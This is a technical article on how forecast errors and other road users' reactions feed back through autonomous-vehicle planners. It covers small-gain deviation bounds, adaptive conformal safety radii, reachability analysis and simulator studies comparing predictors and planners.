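A ring road turns the line of cars into a feedback loop whose gain is the product of all the cars' gains. Twenty drivers who each amplify a wave by 5% have a combined gain of 2.65, so an automated car among them must pass on less than 38% of the wave to satisfy the small-gain condition. *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Wang and Li, 2018) proves that one automated car can always stabilise such a ring near steady driving if it receives the position and speed of every other car.

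In their model, the reaction gain also depends on the situation. Their criterion replaces $1/t_h$ with the slope of a curve that relates a driver's preferred speed to the gap. The curve they use is twice as steep at a 20 m gap as at a 10 m gap, so the same drivers can be string stable in slow, dense traffic and unstable in faster traffic.

On an ordinary road, the wave travels backward and the car that started it never meets it again. If a wrong forecast makes a robotaxi brake unnecessarily, closed-loop deviation measures only the robotaxi's own slowdown, although a car several places behind may have to brake much harder. In *Virtual Rings on Highways*, Molnár, Hopka and colleagues (2022) propose connected cars that adjust their speed to traffic behind them. This can calm a jam, but it also creates a feedback loop on a straight road, so engineers have to choose the gains carefully to keep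 the loop stable.

### What reactions do to the deviation bound

The small-gain bound can include reactions if engineers have a value for $\beta$. Suppose that when the ego vehicle deviates by $|x|$, other people's true paths shift by at most $\beta|x|$. The forecast can then change because people really move and because its error changes. In the gap example, the ego vehicle responds to a 1 m movement of the other car just as it does to a 1 m forecast error, so the same gain $G$ applies to both:

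$$|x| \le G\,(d + s|x| + \beta|x|), \qquad\text{so}\qquad |x| \le \frac{Gd}{1-G(s+\beta)}.$$

The gentler planner has $G = 1$. With $d = 0.3$ m and $s = 0.3$, the bound is 0.43 m if nobody reacts and 1.5 m if $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.7$ there is no bound.

Removing the ego vehicle's track from the predictor's inputs makes $s$ zero in replayed traffic, but not when other road users react. If a driver moves over 50 cm for every metre the ego vehicle moves and the forecast stays the same, the error grows by 50 cm per metre. A predictor that forecasts the reaction correctly keeps $s$ small, but $\beta$ remains in the bound because the driver still moves.

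For a following car, $\beta$ is at least 1, because if the ego vehicle stops 1 m earlier, its follower must too. A planner that responded to the car behind with $G = 1$ would therefore have no deviation bound. The two cars could drift along the road together while keeping the right distance from each other.

### A safety radius that depends on the plan

Many planners protect against forecast errors by keeping an extra distance from each forecast position. Conformal prediction sets this distance from held-out data. Suppose engineers record 99 runs of the same situation and note the largest gap between a pedestrian and the forecast in each run. They set the extra distance to the 90th smallest of these gaps. The pedestrian then has at least a 90% probability of staying within that distance of the forecast throughout a new run. This guarantee holds for any predictor and any distribution of errors.

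The new run must, however, come from the same distribution as the recorded runs, or at least be exchangeable with them. A smaller radius lets the car pass closer to the pedestrian, who may then step further aside than in any recorded run. Changing the plan can therefore invalidate the radius that the plan relies on.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by updating the radius in episodes. In episode $j$, the planner computes a plan for radius $r_j$, and the car executes it many times. Engineers then use the recorded runs to calculate $q_j$, the radius actually needed for that plan.

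The next plan will be different, so $q_j$ alone may be too small. If no control input changes by more than $\Delta$, the pedestrian's position changes by at most $\beta\Delta$, and the distance from the forecast grows by no more than that. The size of $\Delta$ depends in turn on the new radius. Let $L_U$ be the largest change in the plan per metre of change in the radius, and let $\kappa = \beta L_U$. The new radius is then safe if

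$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|.$$

The number $\kappa$ is the loop gain from the radius to the plan, to the pedestrian and back to the radius. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the smallest radius that satisfies this condition is

$$r_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j \le r_j,\\[2ex] \dfrac{q_j - \kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j > r_j.\end{cases}$$

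Suppose $\kappa = 0.3$ and the current radius is 2 m, but 1 m would have been enough in the runs. The next radius is 1.23 m, and the extra 23 cm covers the pedestrian's reaction to the new plan. If the current radius is 1 m but 1.2 m was needed in the runs, the next radius is 1.29 m, or 3 m if $\kappa = 0.9$. At $\kappa = 1$ the radius can no longer grow safely, because each extra metre could change the plan enough to require another metre.

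The guarantee holds for every episode, even if the radius never settles, as long as the first radius is safe and the planner can find a plan for each new one. It also accounts for the limited number of runs. With 1,000 runs per episode, a 90% guarantee at 95% confidence requires roughly the 94th percentile of the recorded distances. With 200 runs it requires the 99th, and with fewer than 150 runs the guarantee is impossible.

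### When the radius settles

Let $r^*$ be the radius that reproduces itself, meaning that a plan made for $r^*$ leads people to move in a way that requires exactly $r^*$. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the distance from $r^*$ satisfies

$$|r_{j+1} - r^*| \le \frac{2\kappa}{1-\kappa}\,|r_j - r^*| + \frac{|\eta_j|}{1-\kappa},$$

where $\eta_j$ is the error in estimating the needed radius from a finite number of runs. The first factor is below 1 only if $\kappa < 1/3$. In that case, if the estimates are never off by more than $C$, the radius ends up within $C/(1-3\kappa)$ of $r^*$. With estimates accurate to 2 cm, that is 5 cm for $\kappa = 0.2$ but 20 cm for $\kappa = 0.3$.

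The limit of 1/3 is stricter than necessary when the estimates are good. If they were exact, the update rule would converge for every $\kappa$ below 1. A radius above $r^*$ would shrink without passing $r^*$, and each episode would remove at least a fraction $(1-\kappa)/(1+\kappa)$ of the remaining distance. A radius below $r^*$ would jump to or above $r^*$ in one episode and then shrink. The limit is stricter because the proof applies the worst factor to every episode, although that factor can occur only when the radius is below $r^*$.

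### A pedestrian and five quadcopters

In the first experiment, a simulated car drives past a pedestrian for five seconds and has to stay at least 0.8 m away. The pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s. The pedestrian also moves away from the car, at 0.5 m/s when the car is 1 m away and at 0.1 m/s when the car is 3 m away. The forecast deliberately leaves out this reaction.

With the update rule, the radius settles near 0.78 m, and the pedestrian stays within it in at least 90% of runs. A radius calculated once and never recalibrated is about 0.54 m, and the pedestrian almost always leaves it. The first plan uses a very large radius, so the car presumably keeps its distance and hardly disturbs the pedestrian, which makes recordings from that plan a poor guide to how the pedestrian moves under later plans. Recalibrating after every episode without allowing for reactions also fails almost completely at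 first, and recovers only once the radius stops changing.

The loss of coverage overstates the danger here, because the pedestrian leaves the radius mainly by stepping away from the car. A pedestrian who tried to run across in front of the car would be a harder test.

In the second experiment, a quadcopter flies past five others whose controllers were trained to avoid collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.6, above the limit for proven convergence. The radius still falls from 8 m to 3.82 m after one episode and to about 1 m after five. The rule would give this result if the other quadcopters barely reacted. The quadcopter also makes better progress toward its goal.

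This experiment provides little evidence on whether the allowance for reactions helps, because no method had a collision, including those that ignore reactions. The researchers attribute this to the other quadcopters' training, which kept the change in their behaviour small. The combined guarantee is also weaker than the guarantee for each quadcopter. With the largest of the five radii, each quadcopter has a 90% probability of staying inside, but the probability that all five stay inside at the same time could be as low as 50%.

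In both experiments, the loop runs from one episode to the next. The other agents react during each run, but the plan is based on a forecast made in advance and never uses their actual positions. A self-driving car makes a new forecast and plan ten times a second, and it can't repeat the same street scene 1,000 times except in simulation. The condition on $\kappa$ therefore shows whether the safety radius settles over many batches of runs, but it doesn't bound the closed-loop deviation within one drive.

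### How the reaction gain grows with the horizon

Small reactions can add up to a very large $\beta$ over a long plan. Suppose that changing the control input by one unit moves the ego vehicle by an extra 0.1 m per step, so its position differs by $0.1t$ after $t$ steps. Let $\Delta y_t$ be the resulting difference in another person's position, and suppose that

$$\Delta y_{t+1} \le 1.1\,\Delta y_t + 0.1\,(0.1t).$$

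The factor of 1.1 means that an existing difference can grow by 10% per step. For example, someone who has started to pass in front of the car may then hurry to get clear. Starting from no difference, the bound after $T$ steps is

$$\beta = 1.1^T - 0.1T - 1.$$

If the plan changes by 0.5 units per metre of radius, then $\kappa = 0.5\beta$. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also give a simpler formula for $\beta$, which is looser because it uses the ego vehicle's final position difference at every step:

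| Steps in the plan | $\beta$ | $\kappa$ | $\beta$ from the simpler formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11 |
| 30 | 13 | 6.7 | 49 |
| 50 | 111 | 56 | 582 |

At ten steps, $\kappa$ is just low enough for proven convergence, but at 11 it is too high. It is above 1 from 17 steps on, which is a plan of only 1.7 seconds if each step takes 0.1 seconds. The radius could still shrink safely when $\kappa = 56$, but a 2 m radius would fall only to 1.98 m if 1 m was enough in the last episode.

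The pedestrian experiment has the same problem. In its model, the pedestrian's direction of escape flips where the positions of the car and pedestrian coincide, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds everywhere. If the two always stay at least 0.8 m apart, differences can grow by up to 7.6% per step. Over the 50 steps of the experiment, the worst-case calculation gives $\beta \approx 45$, so a 1 m/s change in the car's velocity could move the pedestrian by 45 m. This is clearly too much. The reaction never moves the pedestrian faster than 1 m/s, so even two pedestrians pushed in opposite directions for the full five seconds would end up only 10 m further apart.

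Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be too conservative, and suggest estimating both gains from data instead. Engineers would compute plans for a range of radii, record how people respond to each plan, and take the steepest slope between any two results. Under suitable assumptions, this gives an upper bound with a known confidence. But recordings of ordinary traffic can't supply these slopes, because they show only how people responded to the path the vehicle took. The estimate of $L_U$ also fails for a planner that can jump from passing on the left to passing on the right.

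### Retraining a predictor on the traffic it influences

The same loop exists on a longer timescale when a company retrains a predictor on data from its own vehicles. The old predictor affects how the vehicles drive, and the new training data show how people reacted to that driving. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies this kind of feedback in general.

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the distribution of the data moves per unit of change in $\theta$, which makes it a kind of reaction gain. The training loss has two relevant constants: $\gamma$ measures how strongly it curves around its minimum, and $b$ measures how quickly its gradient changes with the data and the parameters. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $b$.) Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most

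$$\frac{\varepsilon b}{\gamma}.$$

If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, which is optimal for the data it gives rise to. This condition matches $\kappa < 1$. The ratio $b/\gamma$ describes how far the model moves when the data change, just as $L_U$ describes how far the plan moves when the radius changes.

For example, suppose the predictor estimates only how far drivers move over for a merging robotaxi. The robotaxi merges more boldly when the forecast is larger, and drivers move over by 0.2 m plus half the forecast. Starting from a forecast of zero, successive rounds of retraining give 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 m, approaching 0.4 m. If drivers instead moved over by 0.2 m plus 1.2 times the forecast, the forecast would grow with every round. Even the stable forecast isn't necessarily a good one, since it is accurate only because the robotaxi's driving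 makes people give it twice as much room as they otherwise would.

Unlike the limit of 1/3, this threshold is exact, because for any loss constants, retraining never converges in some cases where the factor is 1 or more. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that the convergence rate also can't be improved in general. A driving company would find the condition hard to check, though, because it assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

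### Allowing for reactions while replanning

Some planners account for other road users' reactions during a drive. *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a predictor that takes the ego vehicle's planned actions as input. The method divides the possible inputs (the current scene plus the plan) into regions and sets a separate conformal radius for each. When a change in the plan moves the input into another region, the algorithm switches to that region's radius and solves again.

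Within a region, the error distribution may change from one input to another. Wang and colleagues assume that probabilities shift by at most $L_R$ per unit of distance. The shift in a region of diameter $D$ is then at most $L_RD$, and they raise the percentile by that amount. If $L_R = 0.02$ per metre and $D = 1$ m, a 95% guarantee requires the 97th percentile. At $D = 2.5$ m it would require the 100th, and the method gives no guarantee. Smaller regions reduce the correction, but each needs its own data, and the number of regions grows very quickly with the number of road users.

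Wang and colleagues report success rates above 99.5% in simulations with several pedestrians. But the guarantee applies to each time step separately, so with a 5% chance of error per step, a drive of 150 steps could average seven or eight errors. The assumption is also least realistic when a pedestrian switches abruptly from yielding to crossing, which they acknowledge can change the distribution sharply.

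Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, handle such switches by modelling each road user as choosing from a short list of decisions, such as braking or driving through a crossing. The planner learns how the probability of each decision depends on both vehicles' states. A tiny change in the ego vehicle's position can still change someone's decision, but the probability changes gradually, so the planner can take it into account.

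The planner allows for errors in the learned probabilities by preparing for the worst distribution within a certain distance of the learned one. That distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples. In the simplest model, with its two size limits set to 1, the average error in the probability of braking is at most about 27 percentage points after 1,000 examples, at 95% confidence. With 100,000 examples, this bound falls to about 9 points. Because the bound is on an average over situations, the error at one difficult junction could be larger. The method also assumes that engineers know how a person drives after making each decision.

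### Preparing for anything the other car could do

Reachability analysis needs no model of how the other driver reacts, because it covers everywhere the other car could physically go, whatever its driver intends. The simplest version computes the forward reachable set, which contains every position the other car could reach within the planning horizon, and keeps the ego vehicle out of it.

The forward reachable set soon becomes too large. Suppose two cars drive side by side with 1.7 m between them, and each can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s². After 1.3 seconds, the other car could have moved 1.7 m, so the set already extends to the ego vehicle. A planner with a longer horizon would have to brake or move away, even if the other driver was staying in lane.

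*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019) uses the backward reachable set instead. This set contains every relative position and motion of the two cars from which a hostile driver could force a collision despite the ego vehicle's best response. The calculation works backward in time from the collision states, assuming at each step that the other car takes the most dangerous action and the ego vehicle takes the safest one. In the side-by-side example, the ego vehicle can swerve away as fast as the other car swerves toward it, so the situation is safe as long as there is enough room on the far side.

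Engineers compute this set in advance and store it as a table, which the controller reads 100 times a second. Far from the set, the ego vehicle follows its plan. Near its edge, the controller allows only actions that keep an escape available, and chooses the one that best follows the plan. Simpler safety controllers ignore the plan at this point and perform the strongest avoidance manoeuvre.

Leung and colleagues tested the controller on a full-size car in a task where two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a limited distance. It avoided collisions even when the other car was driven carelessly or with intent to collide. It was safer than just following the planner's path, and it was about as safe as switching to full avoidance but smoother.

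This guarantee doesn't depend on $\beta$, $s$ or $d$. If the vehicle model is accurate and the other car stays within its assumed physical limits, the ego vehicle can avoid a collision however wrong the forecast is. But the controller doesn't bound closed-loop deviation, and may increase it whenever it overrides the plan. The table also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 30 grid points per variable, five variables need 24 million entries and ten need 590 trillion. This makes it impractical to extend an exact calculation from one other car to a busy junction.

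Preparing for a hostile driver makes a planner more cautious, and on some roads no amount of caution is enough. Suppose two cars approach each other at 20 m/s on a narrow road and will pass with 1.5 m between them. A driver who can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² could cross that gap in less than 0.8 seconds. If the ego vehicle has no shoulder to swerve onto, it can't rule out a collision, even by stopping. To let it drive there at all, engineers would have to assume that oncoming drivers usually stay in their lane, which is again a prediction about how people behave.

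## What driving tests show about forecast error and closed-loop behaviour

The deviation bound $Gd/(1-Gs)$ is proportional to the fixed forecast error $d$. However, researchers who connected different predictors to the same planner in simulation have mostly found only a weak link between a predictor's accuracy and how well the car drives. This suggests that the size of the forecast error alone does not determine driving performance.

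### Eight predictors, two planners and 50 scenes

Bouzidi and colleagues ran eight predictors with two planners in nuPlan, a driving simulator built from recordings of real traffic. They picked 50 scenes in which the ego vehicle's path met another road user's and the two would have reached the meeting point within about three seconds of each other. One predictor returned the recorded future, which was a perfect forecast because the other road users repeated their recorded motion.

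nuPlan scores each drive between 0 and 1 for progress, comfort and safety, and an at-fault collision sets the score to 0. The average error in the table is for the best of up to six forecast paths. The third column, explained below, measures how much forecasts change from one cycle to the next.

| Predictor | Average error | Change between cycles | Collisions, single-forecast planner | Score | Collisions, contingency planner | Score |
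|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 m | 0 | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 2.61 | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 2.82 | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 3.18 | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 m | 2.70 | 10% | 0.693 | 4% | 0.836 |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 5.46 | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.18 m | 6.13 | 14% | 0.580 | 4% | 0.805 |
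| Simple motion rules (one path / six paths) | 2.93 / 1.52 m | 1.08 / 1.04 | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

Changing the planner made a bigger difference than changing the predictor. Across all eight predictors, the single-forecast planner collided in 55 of 400 drives and the contingency planner in 19. With the single-forecast planner, the simple motion rules had much larger prediction errors than MTR but the same score.

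Perfect forecasts didn't prevent collisions either. The single-forecast planner weighs distance from other road users against other objectives, so it may give up some distance to make progress, and replayed cars don't brake in response to the planner's car.

The contingency planner collided as rarely with MTR-Mini's forecasts as with perfect ones, although MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR. But 50 scenes are too few to rank the predictors. A rate of 2% is one collision and 8% is four, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.05% to 11% and 2% to 19%, so MTR-Mini's advantage over MTR could easily be due to chance.

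Bouzidi and colleagues also grouped the drives by forecast error. With the contingency planner, driving stayed robust up to an average error of about 1.3 m. With the single-forecast planner, lower error brought no meaningful benefit. The gap example's gain of $\tfrac{5}{3}$ would turn a worst-case error of 1.3 m into a deviation bound of 2.2 m, which is too large for most city streets. But the 1.3 m is an average over whole drives and includes only the best path, so the largest errors were presumably much bigger.

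None of these drives included reaction feedback. *REINS* (2026) gives some idea of its effect in a test of two planners on highway recordings. When nearby recorded vehicles could respond to the ego vehicle, the collision rate rose from 6.1% to 6.9% for one planner and from 12.8% to 15.4% for the other.

### Forecasts that change from cycle to cycle

To measure how steady a predictor is, Bouzidi and colleagues compare two forecasts for the same future moment, made one cycle apart:

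$$\text{TC} = \frac{\lVert \hat x_{t|N} - \hat x_{t+1|N-1}\rVert}{v_t}$$

Here $\hat x_{t|N}$ is the position forecast at cycle $t$ for $N$ cycles later, and $v_t$ is the agent's current speed. If the forecast endpoint for a car travelling at 10 m/s shifts by 5 m from one cycle to the next, TC is 0.5 seconds.

The averages in the table are much higher, probably because of slow agents. Wayformer's 3.18 would mean that the endpoint jumps by 32 m every tenth of a second for a car at 10 m/s, but by only 32 cm for a pedestrian at 0.1 m/s.

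Steady forecasts mattered most for the single-forecast planner. The two Autobot models had the least steady forecasts and by far the lowest scores with this planner, even though they collided no more often than Wayformer. Bouzidi and colleagues suspect that Autobot assigns similar probabilities to several paths, so the most likely path keeps changing. These changes make the driving jerky and sometimes keep the optimisation from converging. A change in which paths rank as most likely affects the contingency planner less.

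TC is related to the slope bound $s$ but can't replace it, because TC doesn't divide by how much the predictor's input changed and it penalises a predictor for correcting a mistake. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) proposes a measure that allows corrections. It records on which side two road users are forecast to pass each other, and it accepts a single switch but counts switching back as inconsistent. This would catch the forecasts most likely to make a planner alternate between left and right.

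### Perfect forecasts in more planners

A larger experiment also found little benefit from perfect forecasts. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, tested five planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenes with replayed traffic. Each planner used its usual forecasts, perfect forecasts or none at all. The scores are out of 100:

| Planner | Usual forecasts | Perfect forecasts | No forecasts |
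|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 93.8 | 41.1 |
| DTPP | 64.5 | 53.7 | 51.1 |
| GameFormer | 35.0 | 33.9 | 30.2 |
| GameFormer + DIPP | 79.8 | 81.0 | 58.1 |
| DIPP | 73.4 | 74.2 | 49.6 |

PDM-Closed does very well with a forecast that assumes all other road users keep a constant speed. On 80 harder scenes where other vehicles react, perfect forecasts lowered the scores of two other planners, DTPP from 37 to 25 and DIPP from 21 to 13.

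Distelzweig and colleagues think the candidate paths the planners consider limit their performance. Giving PDM-Closed a larger and more varied set of paths raised its score on the harder scenes from 42 to 64. Learned planners may also have adapted to the typical errors of their own predictors during training. Replacing a predictor's forecasts with the truth is also a perturbation, so under the deviation bound it can move the car by up to $B(d)$, but the bound doesn't guarantee that the move is an improvement.

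*From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (2023) also found that a more accurate predictor didn't help a real robot navigate better. The robot moved among people using either a constant-velocity rule or a learned predictor, and the rule was more accurate.

### Measuring error during the drive

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* found a stronger link between forecast error and closed-loop behaviour when researchers measured the error while the car was driving. They tested eight predictors with two planners in a simulator whose road users react to the ego vehicle. The planners were RVO, which looks only a short time ahead, and DESPOT, which takes uncertainty and interaction into account. Each experiment tested every predictor in 50 scenes.

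The researchers first measured each predictor's ADE on recordings from the simulator. This ADE had no significant correlation with driving performance, which combined safety, speed and comfort. With DESPOT, driving tended to be better with the less accurate predictors. When the researchers measured ADE on the forecasts made during the drives, the correlation was much stronger. They attribute 77.0% of the original mismatch between ADE and driving performance with RVO, and 70.3% with DESPOT, to the gap between recorded and interactive behaviour.

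These percentages are based on changes in the correlation coefficient. If −1 counts as perfect agreement, meaning that lower error always gives better driving, the reported changes imply that the coefficient went from 0 to −0.77 for RVO and from +0.65 to −0.51 for DESPOT. With only eight predictors, the 95% interval around −0.77 runs from about −0.96 to −0.14, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

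The 77.0% and 70.3% also don't measure reaction feedback alone. When the ego vehicle drives differently, other people respond differently, but the predictor also has to forecast in different situations.

Computing time also affected the scores. When the predictor and planner had to run in real time, a constant-velocity rule scored 0.753 and the learned predictor LaneGCN scored 0.637. With about 30 times as long to compute, their scores rose to 0.761 and 0.742. This fits the margin analysis, in which delay can do more harm than a moderate loss of accuracy.

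Unlike Bouzidi and colleagues, these researchers found only a weak link between steady forecasts and driving performance. The planners may explain the difference. A change in the forecast for six seconds ahead has little effect on RVO, and DESPOT plans for more than one possible future.

### Training the predictor in closed loop

If errors do their damage by feeding back, training a predictor on the consequences of its own errors should help. Yadav and Meisen compared a version of their network that had practised recovering from its own drift with a version that had learned only from recordings. In tests, the car followed the network's most likely path for six seconds in replayed traffic. These are the collision rates at a busy intersection in Frankfurt:

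| Time between forecasts | Forecasts per drive | Trained on recordings only | Also trained in closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 s | 1 | 1.43% | 1.31% |
| 3.0 s | 2 | 2.07% | 1.31% |
| 2.0 s | 3 | 3.19% | 1.33% |
| 1.5 s | 4 | 5.88% | 1.51% |
| 1.0 s | 6 | 10.13% | 2.08% |
| 0.5 s | 12 | 14.04% | 5.81% |

With a single forecast there is no feedback, and the two versions are almost equally safe. They differ more when the network forecasts repeatedly from positions that its own errors have produced. Closed-loop training cut collisions by up to 79.5% at this intersection and by up to 27.0% on nuScenes, a standard dataset with less dense traffic.

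On nuScenes, both versions stayed equally close to the recorded human path on average. A displacement measure would therefore not have detected the improvement. These results concern forecasts of the ego vehicle, so they don't show how much closed-loop training would help a predictor of other people's paths.

*ChauffeurNet* (2018) had described a similar pattern. A network trained without perturbed examples made smaller errors on recordings than the full version but drove far worse, because it couldn't return to its path after a disturbance.

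### Equal errors with unequal consequences

Staying close to a human driver's path isn't a reliable sign of safe driving. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, examined the plans of VaVAM, a network that turns camera images into a path for the ego vehicle. The median distance from the human path was 1.2 m for plans from drives with a collision and 2.0 m for plans from completed drives. The two groups came from different drives, so differences between the scenes may explain some of the gap.

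Zhang and colleagues then smoothed the middle of each plan while keeping its endpoint. This changed the plans' average distance from the human path by only 3 cm, but VaVAM's driving score rose from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. Another network, UniAD, improved from 27.8 to 37.3 even though its plans moved slightly further from the human path. Paths centimetres apart can require very different steering, and before smoothing, 44% of the points in VaVAM's plans broke limits on acceleration, jerk or turning.

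The direction of an error also matters. If a car is about to pass a cyclist, a forecast that puts the cyclist 30 cm too far away is more dangerous than one that puts the cyclist 30 cm too close, but both add 0.3 m to $d$. *AirPlayground* (2026) measured this kind of effect in simulated drones. Error at the end of the planned path correlated with collisions at only 0.18, while heading error correlated at 0.51. Among plans with similar average errors, 37.2% of those that reduced clearance from an obstacle led to collisions, compared with 13.1% of those that increased it.

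One remedy is to weight each error by its effect on the plan. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) does this with the gradient of a planning cost, which measures how quickly the cost changes as the forecast position moves. The small-gain theorem works with any valid measure of signal size, so engineers could build similar weights into $d$, $s$ and $G$. However, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes in the forecast, so it would miss a planner's jump from one side of an obstacle to the other.

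Better scoring on recordings may also help predict closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving systems and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between closed-loop performance and a score that combines several aspects of a plan. The correlation was 0.83 for progress along the route and only 0.45 for the collision part of the score.

The size of the error is still useful if the planner takes it into account. Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation*, made a robot widen its safety margin according to the errors it had recently measured in its forecasts. In 300 simulated runs with a moving obstacle, this reduced the share of runs with physical contact from 10.0% to 1.33% and lengthened the average trip by 0.68 seconds.

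### Bounded deviation and safety

A deviation bound guarantees safety only if the reference path has enough clearance. If the reference path stays at least $c$ metres from everyone and the deviation is at most $B$, the perturbed drive keeps a clearance of at least $c - B$ in replayed traffic. If other people move by up to $\beta$ metres per metre of deviation, the guaranteed clearance falls to

$$c - (1+\beta)B.$$

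With $c = 0.6$ m and $B = 0.4$ m, 20 cm remain if nobody reacts. At $\beta = 0.5$ nothing remains.

Deviation can also make a drive safer. With the contingency planner, the shortest time to collision in each scene averaged 1.33 seconds with MTR-Mini and 1.11 seconds with perfect forecasts, although these times varied widely between scenes. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that uncertain forecasts make this planner more cautious, and it drove slightly slower with MTR-Mini.

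A car that never moves is useless, even though it has no deviation and causes few collisions. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, describe an add-on that improves a learned planner's paths. When they removed its reward for progress, collisions on 36 test routes fell from 10 to 2, but completed routes also fell, from 22 to 15. They warn that stalled cars may never reach the dangerous part of a scene.

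The add-on also rejects plans that come too close to a forecast position. Without this check, collisions rose from 10 to 17 over almost the same distance. Hu and colleagues call the check "prediction-conditioned rather than a formal safety certificate", because a wrong forecast can invalidate the clearance it calculates. The check uses only each road user's most likely path. Requiring clearance from every path with at least a 10% probability would have left the car without an acceptable plan in 22.6% of cases, up from 11.2%.

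These collision rates are averages over the chosen scenes. If a system had no collisions in 50 scenes, its true rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. Demonstrating a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenes without a collision. Even that result would apply only to similar scenes, whereas a gain bound has to cover the worst error in every scene that meets its conditions.

### Measuring the loop gain directly

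Engineers could measure how the loop responds to forecast errors by adding a known shift to the forecasts:

1. Drive a scene with replayed traffic and fixed random seeds, and save every forecast and every position of the car.
2. Drive it again, but give the planner the saved forecasts plus a shift of size $d$. The predictor can't respond to the car's motion in this run, so the deviation $D_{\text{frozen}}$ comes from the planner and vehicle alone.
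3. Drive it a third time with the predictor running normally, and add the same shift to its forecasts. The deviation $D_{\text{live}}$ includes input feedback.
4. Repeat this with other scenes and with shifts of different sizes and patterns.

For a constant shift in a linear loop that has settled, $D_{\text{live}} = D_{\text{frozen}}/(1-\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loop gain for that shift. Therefore

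$$\ell = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{frozen}}}{D_{\text{live}}}.$$

Suppose the predictor in the gap example reports only 60% of any gap error, so $s = 0.4$. A constant shift of 30 cm moves the car 30 cm with saved forecasts and 50 cm with live ones, which gives $\ell = 0.4$. The worst-case loop gain is higher, at $\tfrac{5}{3} \times 0.4 = 0.67$, because a constant shift isn't the worst pattern for this loop. A shift that flips sign at every step would be even more misleading as a test of the worst case, because the loop filters most of it out.

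Varying the size of the shift $d$ can reveal jumps in the response. If halving $d$ halves the deviation, the response is roughly linear. If a shift of 1 mm still moves the car by 4 m, the planner has switched sides and has no finite incremental gain there. Repeating the test with reactive traffic would show how much other people's responses add to the deviation.

Nobody appears to have published this measurement for a learned predictor in traffic, but several experiments come close. In *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (2025), a simulated robot using MPC received wrong forecasts for the agent ahead over ten consecutive steps and slowed modestly. This single example was intended to show how to trace such a slowdown back to the forecasts. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) corrupted the outputs of various driving modules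 and compared the smallest distance to an obstacle and the largest deviation from the lane with those in fault-free drives. The system tolerated single random errors, so the researchers also tested persistent errors.

Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift & Drift*, added noise to the acceleration and steering commands of five planners in nuPlan. Some of the noise was independent at every step, and some drifted slowly, with each error lasting about half a second. These are the scores out of 100 at the highest noise level in replayed traffic:

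| Planner | No noise | Independent noise | Drifting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL, trained by trial and error | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| PLUTO, mainly imitates human drivers | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner, imitates human drivers | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF, imitates human drivers | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |

Drifting noise did more harm, although the noise formulas imply that its standard deviation was only about half that of the other noise. The gap example behaves similarly, passing slow errors in full but suppressing rapid ones. CaRL lost only about 7 points, which suggests that its loop corrects disturbances much better. But the scores don't measure how far each car moved, and noise added to the commands bypasses the predictor.

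Noise in the planners' observations also reaches the forecasts. In *REINS*, noise equal to 5% of each variable's standard deviation raised the collision rate of the weaker planner from 12.8% to 15.4%, and 10% noise raised it to 19.9%. Doubling the noise nearly tripled the added collisions. Added collisions can grow faster than the noise even in a linear loop, because a collision occurs only when the deviation exceeds the clearance.

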